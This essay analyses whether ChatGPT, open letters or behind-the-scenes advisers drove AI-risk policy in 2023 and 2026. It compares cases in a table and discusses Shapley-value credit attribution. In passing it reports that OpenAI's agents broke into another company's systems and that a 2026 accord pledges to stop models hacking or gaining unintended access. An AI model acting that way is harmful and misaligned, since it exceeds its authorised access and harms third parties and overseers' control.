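The best comparison is between Britain's policy and its own earlier position. Its March white paper, published four months after ChatGPT's release, gave existential risk only one sentence. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) concludes that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. Chatbots helped create the crisis, but someone had to frame AI that way. According to ITPro Today, lawmakers were only beginning to consider how to respond to chatbots when Sunak announced the summit in June. Someone who thinks ChatGPT alone was enough could reply that governments are slow and that ministers would have reached the same view by autumn.

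### Letters without a chatbot

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, calling for research to keep AI safe and beneficial. The following year a White House committee considered superintelligent AI and decided that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". In the Asilomar principles of January 2017, the institute called for planning against catastrophic and existential risks. That August, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies asked the United Nations to deal with autonomous weapons. California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018, but no national government adopted a policy like those of 2023.

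These letters are imperfect comparisons. The 2015 letter mainly called for research, and some followed, funded by $10 million from Musk. The letter did not call for regulation, so the fact that it produced none does not make it a failure.

The same history supports Haydn Belfield's remark that existential-risk groups had lobbied for years, and that the world had changed rather than their skill. His reasoning works for the timing of the policies but not for their content. A constant influence cannot explain why something happened when it did, but it can still be necessary for it to happen. Years of unsuccessful lobbying can leave behind papers, acquaintances and job applicants that officials turn to once they want them. The lobbying was not entirely constant either. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience dates from 2020 and the Horizon fellowships from 2022, so the movement had more people near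 government when ChatGPT arrived. Belfield was also talking about groups that lobbied on pandemics and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and he complained that the world had "gotten worse", so he was not attributing the whole change to a chatbot.

Hindsight makes the idea that ChatGPT alone would have been enough look more plausible than it should. Elmore argues in *Overton window shift amnesia* that once a cause has won, people forget how much resistance it met. When she began organising PauseAI US, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was all but impossible. Elmore has an obvious stake in the idea that organising works, but experts who now find the government's interest in AI inevitable generally did not predict it in 2021.

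The institute published another statement in October 2025, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The American government did not adopt the idea. Weeks later, Fortune (2025) covered a dispute over a "doomer industrial complex" that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed for public hostility to the technology. In December, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The White House was much less receptive than it had been to the pause letter, even though the new statement had wider political support.

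### The order, the letter and the accord of 2026

That White House changed its policy in June 2026, a shift Cameron (2026) called drastic in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. In April, Anthropic had released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of organisations. On 2 June, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) credits Mythos and a similar OpenAI system with reshaping the administration's approach.

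Private influence nearly stopped this order. Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May, and executives had been invited to the ceremony. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, he called it off after a night of pressure from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had by then left the administration and reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". The May draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. The final text also ruled out compulsory licensing.

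The order that followed Mythos is the best evidence that technology can move a government by itself. The administration disliked safety campaigners and no open letter seems to have prompted the order, yet it still included tests of frontier models. But Mythos demonstrated a dangerous ability directly, and a treasury secretary could easily see the risk of software that breaks into banks, whereas someone had to explain how a chatbot like ChatGPT could lead to biological weapons or loss of control.

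The events of 2023 also made Trump's order easier to write. Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) mentions that companies had been giving models to a testing centre in the Commerce Department for a few years. Biden's administration announced that centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, during the Bletchley summit. Trump's officials were extending an arrangement from 2023, so their order is not evidence of what a government would have done if nobody had campaigned that year. Company executives had also met officials about cybersecurity before the signing.

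The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came eight weeks later, on 28 July. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it appeared with 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, whereas few people at the leading companies had signed the pause letter. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) linked the letter to a major security incident at OpenAI, whose agents had broken into another company's systems that month. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) bases its case on the prospect that AI will soon do AI research, and does not mention the incident.

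On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists Musk and Zuckerberg among the signatories, four months after they helped delay the order. The accord is not a law and names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

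The letter came before the accord, but the accord contains none of the tools the employees wanted for slowing AI development internationally. Its promise to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems fits the summer's incidents much better than it fits the letter. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) also connects the concern about AI safety to recent breaches by AI agents. The letter may have helped in other ways, such as making it easier for chief executives to call for restraint. However, plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over attempts to coordinate the pace of AI.

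Crowell & Moring compares the accord to the voluntary commitments of 2023. A president who worried about AI and one who promised not to stifle it both ended up with unenforceable promises from much the same companies. Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Sunak had reached a similar position by November 2025, when he said "The right thing to do here is not to regulate" (quoted in Olson, 2025, *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*). Voluntary promises suit the companies and need no vote, so the US and UK may produce them after most AI shocks, whoever has been campaigning.

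In October a new federal task force told laboratories to report incidents and began a 120-day study (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed that each company would hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and aim for a board review by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The government's own testing centre has no permanent head, has stopped publishing research and has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026).

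Public alarm is much greater than it was in 2023. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an advocate's account of the November elections, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the voters' backlash. He also cites polling in which four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development. In April 2023, very few people named AI when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. If alarm decided policy by itself, the United States should have stronger rules now than it did then. A bill called the FRONTIER Act is before Congress, but Wiblin expects that a strong law would need enough votes to override Trump's veto.

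### The cases side by side

| Case | Technical shock | Public letter | Placed advisers | Receptive government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 letter | None as visible as ChatGPT | Yes | None known | Interested in AI, not in extinction | Research grants |
| 2017 letters | None as visible as ChatGPT | Yes | None known | Mostly no | State resolution; no treaty on autonomous weapons |
| Italy, 2023 | ChatGPT | Just published; not the stated reason | None known | Yes | Temporary ban over privacy |
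| China, 2023 | ChatGPT and local rivals | No known role | Unknown | Yes | Binding rules, mainly on content |
| European Parliament, 2023 | ChatGPT | Yes | Advocates and companies lobbied | Yes | Duties to test foundation models |
| G7, 2023 | ChatGPT | Yes | Probably, through member governments | Yes | Voluntary code with tests for dangerous abilities |
| US Congress, 2023 | ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Divided | Forums, no comprehensive law |
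| White House, 2023 | ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Voluntary commitments and executive order |
| Britain, 2023 | ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Summit and testing institute |
| United States, late 2025 | None as sudden | Yes | Mostly hostile | No | Order against state AI laws |
| United States, June 2026 | Mythos | None known to have prompted it | On both sides | Divided | Voluntary tests before release |
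| United States, September 2026 | Breaches by AI agents | Yes | Company leaders | Only to voluntary measures | Voluntary accord |

Every national or international policy on AI risk in the table followed a technical shock, and the letters published without one led to no such policy. This is only weak evidence that a shock is necessary and a letter is not. If a letter without a shock led to policy one time in five, to take an illustrative rate, three in a row would still fail about 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The failures of 2015, 2017 and 2025 are therefore only about twice as likely if such letters never work as they are if such letters work one time in five.

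A worse problem with the table is that every large democracy that met the chatbots in 2023 also heard about the letters, because both were news around the world. The rows for that year differ mostly in their governments. Testing the ChatGPT-alone explanation would require a case with a chatbot shock and a receptive government but no letters and no advisers, and the table has none unless Italy or China counts.

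A receptive government is also hard to identify without looking at what it did. Sunak seems receptive because he held a summit, but in March 2023 his ministers seemed relaxed. Trump cancelled one order in May 2026 and signed another twelve days later. Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, has published case studies of earlier crises that suggest looking instead at how people frame the crisis, who has legitimate authority, whether channels for coordination exist, and whether the main actors' incentives align. A researcher could record most of these before knowing what the government did. Letters could affect the framing and advisers could provide a channel, which is another reason not to treat letters and advisers as alternatives to the shock.

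Finally, the governments copied one another. Statisticians call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who pointed out in 1889 that societies with the same custom may have borrowed it from a common source. The White House, the G7 and the European Union all raised concerns about models that copy themselves. If one adviser suggested the idea to the White House and the others borrowed it, the three texts count as one piece of evidence. The G7's drafts from May to October 2023 would show when the idea entered the text and which government proposed it, and would probably be more informative than another row in the table.

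## Judging claims of credit and dividing credit between causes

Advocates began claiming credit for the policies of 2023 before the two governments had finished them. On 21 September, more than a month before the executive order and the Bletchley summit, the Future of Life Institute wrote in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) that its pause letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". Critics soon made claims about the influence of donors and lobbyists. Most people who have judged the year as a whole had something to gain from their conclusions, so the evidence they give matters more than how confident they sound.

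### Campaigners and their funders

The institute listed developments since the letter, including a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, and polls showing public worry. It did not say that the letter had caused any of these, but many readers would have assumed it had. On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre added the executive order, the Bletchley summit and the AI Act itself, which the European Commission had proposed two years before the letter. He also wrote that the letter "represented" a widespread and rapidly growing concern, which is a more modest claim because a concern must already exist before a letter can represent it.

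The signatories whom the institute quoted in September disagreed about the letter's effect. Stuart Russell said that governments had in effect been answering warnings about AI with an out-of-office reply, and that after the letter they came back and read their email. Gary Marcus saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and pointed out that no new laws had passed. As a signatory, Marcus had no obvious reason to belittle the letter, so his verdict deserves some weight, although he gave it before the order and the summit. Jaan Tallinn found the public's response "mindblowing", but Monmouth's January poll suggests that the letter may have made him aware of a worry the public already had.

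The institute has made at least one narrower claim. *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* reported that Britain had invited China to the summit "as encouraged by FLI". That wording would be accurate even if no British official had read the institute's advice, but a researcher could check the claim by comparing when the institute gave the advice with when officials decided to invite China.

The Center for AI Safety was bolder, writing in *AISN #28*, its review of the year, that the extinction statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders in the US and UK". As evidence it cited Sunak's reply that his government was "looking very carefully at this" and White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre's answer to a question about the statement. The replies show that both leaders' offices had heard of the statement, but a prime minister who planned to do nothing might also have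 promised to look carefully. Jean-Pierre's answer is slightly better evidence, because a few months earlier she had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI. Something had made the subject respectable at the White House by then, but it could as easily have been the May meeting with the chief executives as the statement.

Open Philanthropy's chief executive was more careful in claiming credit. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, writes that its funding played a "(sometimes modest) role" in some of the year's events, and that its grantees contributed to the Bletchley summit and the executive order. Without its efforts, he thinks, "policymakers would have been slower to act". This claim is about timing and leaves open whether they would have acted anyway. Berger had reason to play up Open Philanthropy's role because he wanted other funders to join the field, but also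 to play it down because the press had been asking whether the organization had too much influence.

Berger also counts the extinction statement as a success for a grantee. Open Philanthropy had funded some of both the public alarm and the private advice, so it can claim credit whichever explanation is right. Its claim doesn't help much in choosing between them.

Smaller campaign groups have less evidence that they influenced policy. According to Longterm Wiki, PauseAI held its first protest in May 2023 outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and another at Bletchley in November. The second came too late to explain the summit, and nothing connects the first to London or Washington. ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, also ran a short campaign around the summit. The strategist behind its current work mentions that campaign in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*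 (2026) without claiming it had any effect. He admits that even when the group later ran a longer campaign using traditional methods, "it was hard to know how instrumental we were". The admission is credible because the rest of the essay advertises the group's success since then.

That later success shows how hard such claims are to judge even when they include numbers. ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign. A commenter counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112, searched for what five of them had said about AI, and found that just one had spoken about superintelligence. The commenter was drawing the pollsters' distinction between agreement and salience, since a lawmaker can sign a statement about extinction and then spend the year on other things.

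The most direct argument on these forums for private influence is *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), by a co-founder of CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation. The author guesses that outsiders never see about 90 percent of policy work inside administrations, and recommends being a "useful assistant" who helps officials with their own problems until they trust the adviser enough to ask about larger risks. A colleague objected that insiders may have been able to push for policies only because of outside pressure. The author partly agreed, replying that press coverage had created opportunities but that someone still had to use them.

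A commenter who works in the same French circles doubted that CeSIA had caused the successes it hinted at, and pointed out that outsiders can't see or correct behind-the-scenes work that goes badly. Its successes are hard to confirm for the same reason. The author's main measure is how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite language they already find acceptable, so a high count may mean that the government shaped CeSIA, a problem that also arises when counting a lobbyist's wins.

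A footnote to *The invisible side of AI governance* withdraws an earlier draft's claim that the general public has no power, partly because CeSIA uses polls in its own private meetings. A poll showing broad support lets an adviser tell an official that a measure carries no political risk. The ControlAI strategist says he shares the extinction statement more often than any other evidence. In both cases, public opinion or a public text was used in a private conversation, so it is odd to ask whether the public material or the conversation persuaded the official.

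### Capture, propaganda and failure

Critics who allege undue influence disagree about whom it served. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies to Create Silicon Valley Favoring AI Policies* (2023) charges that Open Philanthropy's fellows helped the leading AI companies. It relies on Politico's reporting, including a worry that talk of distant catastrophe was crowding out topics the companies would rather avoid. David Sacks thinks the same donors turned the public against the industry. The two accounts can't both describe the main effect of the money, although a policy could help large AI companies and hurt small ones.

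*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports Sacks's evidence for a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a small circle of donors. That total includes research, so only part of it could have paid for publicity. Sacks also cites a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents but only 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He blames "propaganda money" for the difference, but the two countries differ in many other ways, and a single poll cannot show what Americans thought before the funding began.

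Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears these donors talk about. The polls of 2023 support him. If the donors' money had produced the public alarm, it would presumably have produced more alarm about extinction. Sacks is a venture capitalist who wants little regulation, so he benefits if politicians think public worry is artificial. Adelstein supports the movement, so he also has a stake, though a smaller one.

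Critics also tend to treat evidence of contact as evidence of control. In 2024 The Daily Beast published an article on effective altruists in government, and later added an editor's note correcting a statement about RAND drafting Biden's order. The article now calls the order "heavily shaped" by RAND, which still overstates the evidence for anything outside section 4. It also treats officials' use of "P(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, as a sign of the movement's influence. Lina Khan, who headed the Federal Trade Commission, put her estimate at 15 percent. But she could have learned the term from a newspaper, in which case her answer would be better evidence for the influence of public alarm.

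Some evidence for the critics comes from inside the movement. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that the AI safety community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do, for example by pursuing influence in governments and favouring people worried about AI for jobs and grants. An insider had little to gain by conceding this, so it is good evidence that members of the movement sought influence, but it does not show how much they obtained. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* claims that effective altruists were "dominating" how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. If they had dominated the White House, they would probably have got more than reports on large training runs in an order that also covered civil rights and collective bargaining.

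Other writers think the public campaign failed. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) concludes "It Didn't Work", since companies sped up instead of pausing. Gizmodo is right if the only test is whether anyone paused, and the Future of Life Institute admits that no one did. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* uses a broader test. It concludes that the letter failed in its immediate aim but helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. It also mentions worried voters, the White House's pledges and regulators "from Europe to China", but doesn't show that the letter affected any of them.

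### Sunak, Clifford and Anthropic

Two of the main witnesses to the Bletchley summit later took jobs at Anthropic, whose chief executive had met Sunak in May 2023. Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser in 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then vetted former ministers' jobs, called him "the driving force behind" the summit in its *Business Appointment Application* (2025). It found nothing to suggest that he had made decisions in office in expectation of the job. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision specific to Anthropic, and Sunak said the company had approached him after he stopped leading his party. He promised the fees to a charity he and his wife had founded.

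The committee relied largely on information from Sunak and the Cabinet Office, and it asked only whether the job looked like a reward. Dario Amodei could have persuaded Sunak by honest means in May 2023 without either man thinking about a job. The committee also acknowledged that some of Sunak's policies could be seen as benefiting a company like Anthropic.

Matt Clifford joined Anthropic in September 2026 as managing director for international affairs, responsible for governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. He was still chair of ARIA, the UK government's agency for ambitious research. A department had reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards, but The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that he announced he was resigning as ARIA's chair five days after joining Anthropic.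 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, had raised a conflict of interest, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). In openDemocracy, Tom Darling, who runs a group campaigning on AI and jobs, argued for a compulsory gap before policymakers can join companies they were meant to regulate.

These jobs are weak evidence about the causes of the summit. Anthropic would want a well-connected former prime minister whether a letter, a chatbot or Amodei had first made him worry about AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the company had a 5 percent chance of hiring him if its executives had persuaded him in 2023 and a 4 percent chance if they had not. Learning of the job would then raise the odds that they had persuaded him by only a quarter.

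The jobs matter more when judging the two men's testimony. Clifford described his work on the summit in an interview soon after it ended, almost three years before Anthropic hired him, so his salary can't have influenced that account. Anything either man says now about Anthropic's part in the events of 2023, or about the value of the summit, deserves more scepticism.

### Policy windows

Public campaigners and private advisers can both be right to claim credit for a policy if their work combined to produce it. The political scientist John Kingdon, who separated the choice of subject from the choice of policy, also described how the two come together. In his account, problems gain and lose attention, specialists refine proposals, and the political mood and the people in office change, all largely independently. When a pressing problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide,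 a *policy window* opens briefly, and somebody has to connect the proposal to the problem before it closes.

In 2023, the attention could have come from ChatGPT and the letters, the proposals from think tanks, and the favourable politics from two leaders who were able to act without a new law. Congress had the attention and the proposals but lacked the favourable politics. This explanation closely fits Berger's account, in which the public's interest surprised Open Philanthropy, but many of its grantees had worked on AI for years and were "well-prepared" when the debate began. However, a funder would say this about its early grants whether or not they had made much difference. Sunak's case is better evidence, because his early contact with Altman became useful only once the public was using ChatGPT and he was prime minister.

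The theory fits the proposals less well. White House officials reportedly had to ask the companies for proposed rules in May, which suggests that nobody had a suitable set of pledges ready. The best-prepared proposals, including Alstott's detailed plan for licensing, did not become policy. Britain's summit does not seem to have been a long-standing proposal either. In these cases officials created the opportunity to make policy first and then looked for a proposal.

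Policy windows are also too easy to see after the event. Every new policy has a problem, a proposal and politicians who allowed it, so a researcher can find all three whenever a government acts. Kingdon's account is more useful when somebody says beforehand which of the three is missing. Someone who predicted in June 2023 that Congress would pass nothing, because the politics were unfavorable, would have tested the theory properly.

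The account also affects how much an adviser's absence would have mattered. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a forum essay, argues that as AI improves, calls for regulation will grow and some ideas that now seem absurd will become mainstream, particularly if effective altruists push for them. If so, more policy windows will open, and advisers whose proposal missed the one in 2023 could try again in the next. The advisers' contribution would then have been to bring some provisions forward by a year or two, which is close to what Berger claims.

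### The radical flank effect

Campaigners can also help a policy they dislike if their bolder demand makes it look reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive *radical flank effect*. The effect is negative if a movement's boldest members discredit everyone on their side, including its moderates.

Demands in 2023 varied widely. Around the time the pause letter appeared, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published an article in *Time* that went much further, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide halt and said governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. A six-month pause sounded mild by comparison, and a duty to report test results sounded milder still.

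The best evidence for a positive effect comes from the European Parliament, where twelve members responded to the pause letter with a more moderate request for a global summit. The chief executives who signed the extinction statement in May may have behaved similarly. None of them had signed the pause letter, which asked their companies to stop work, and the statement was easier to accept because it made no demands. But they might have signed it just as readily without the pause letter, and Hendrycks had kept the statement short for other reasons.

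The evidence is weaker for the policies themselves. A positive effect requires someone who would have refused the moderate policy without the bold demand. The companies were already doing much of what they pledged in July, so they hardly needed to be frightened into agreeing, and Microsoft publicly supported stricter rules. Voters did not find a pause radical, since more than half of YouGov's respondents supported one. So if the pause letter made smaller measures look moderate, it did so for officials and executives.

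Aguirre organised the letter, but his comments don't help much with this question. He told Axios that the voluntary commitments were "not nearly up to the task" and called the British summit process the best hope for slowing AI down. A campaigner who wants more would call the compromise inadequate whether or not his campaign had helped to produce it.

There is also some evidence of a negative effect. Reid Hoffman told Axios that the people who wrote the pause letter had lost credibility with AI developers and that their "virtue signaling" was hurting "the cause". Hoffman was not a neutral judge of the letter, because he had co-founded Inflection, which was building large models and would have had to pause. An article in the libertarian magazine *Reason* linked two AI bills to ideas their sponsors had never proposed. It introduced the bills by recalling the idea of bombing data centres and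 comparing AI's extremists with Just Stop Oil, a British climate group known for disruptive protests.

By 2026 the word "pause" seems to have become a liability. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, attributes the wide support for that year's letter from lab employees partly to its distinction between "pacing" and earlier terms such as pause, slowdown or shutdown. The letter also avoided spelling out the full threat. The earlier demand for a pause may have hurt the letter, since the employees had to distance themselves from it, or helped, since "pacing" sounds moderate only to someone who has heard people demand a pause. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter implied a simpler connection in 2026 when it introduced Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for an option to slow down with the words "Three years after FLI's Pause Letter".

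### Why percentages mislead

If several causes combined, it is tempting to give each one a percentage. The best-known way to do this is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. It treats the causes as arriving one at a time and gives each the amount that it adds on arrival. Because that amount depends on what is already there, the method averages over every possible order:

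**share of a cause = average, over all orders, of (result once it arrives − result just before it arrives)**

If ChatGPT, public alarm and private advisers are the three causes, they can arrive in six orders. The result is 1 if the policy happens and 0 if it does not. For each order, the table shows which arrival brings about the policy under each of two assumptions.

| Order of arrival | If all three were needed | If ChatGPT and either of the others sufficed |
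|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, alarm, advisers | Advisers | Alarm |
| ChatGPT, advisers, alarm | Alarm | Advisers |
| Alarm, ChatGPT, advisers | Advisers | ChatGPT |
| Alarm, advisers, ChatGPT | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| Advisers, ChatGPT, alarm | Alarm | ChatGPT |
| Advisers, alarm, ChatGPT | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| **Shares** | **One third each** | **ChatGPT 2/3, alarm 1/6, advisers 1/6** |

The but-for test gives different answers depending on how the causes combined. If ChatGPT, public alarm and the advisers were all needed, removing any one of them would have prevented the policy, so the test gives each full credit, for a total of 300 percent. If ChatGPT and either of the other two were enough, removing only the alarm or only the advisers would have changed nothing. The test then gives neither any credit, although removing both would have prevented the policy.

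Shapley shares avoid both results and always add up to the whole, but they are easy to misread. A share of one third sounds as if two thirds of the policy would have survived without that cause, but if all three causes were needed, none of it would have.

Very different histories can also produce the same shares. Suppose that policies are scored for strength from 0 to 100, and that ChatGPT alone would have produced a policy scoring 40, ChatGPT with either alarm or advisers 60, and all three together 100. Without ChatGPT, there would have been no policy. Across the six orders in which the causes can be added, alarm adds 20 once, 40 twice and nothing three times, an average of about 17. The advisers also average about 17 and ChatGPT about 67, so the shares are again one sixth, one sixth and two thirds. Yet losing public alarm would have weakened this policy by 40 points, whereas it would have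 made no difference in the table's last column.

The shares also depend on how an analyst lists the causes. If all three causes were needed, private advisers get a third of the credit. If the analyst instead counts RAND and the White House's other advisers as two separate causes, both needed, each of the four causes gets a quarter and the advisers together get half, even though the events of 2023 are the same.

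The six orders also don't describe what happened. ChatGPT came first and prompted much of the alarm, so any order that puts the alarm before ChatGPT is partly fictional. But counting only the two orders that begin with ChatGPT would be worse. Under both of the table's assumptions, ChatGPT would then get no credit, because it never completes the set, even though no policy would have happened without it.

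A funder needs a different number, the chance that their contribution will make the difference next time. Suppose a new technical shock arrives, capable advisers are 80 percent likely to be in place already, and nobody else would raise public alarm. If a policy requires the shock, alarm and advisers together, a successful effort to raise alarm will be decisive 80 percent of the time. If the shock and either alarm or advisers are enough, the same effort will be decisive only 20 percent of the time, when the advisers are missing.
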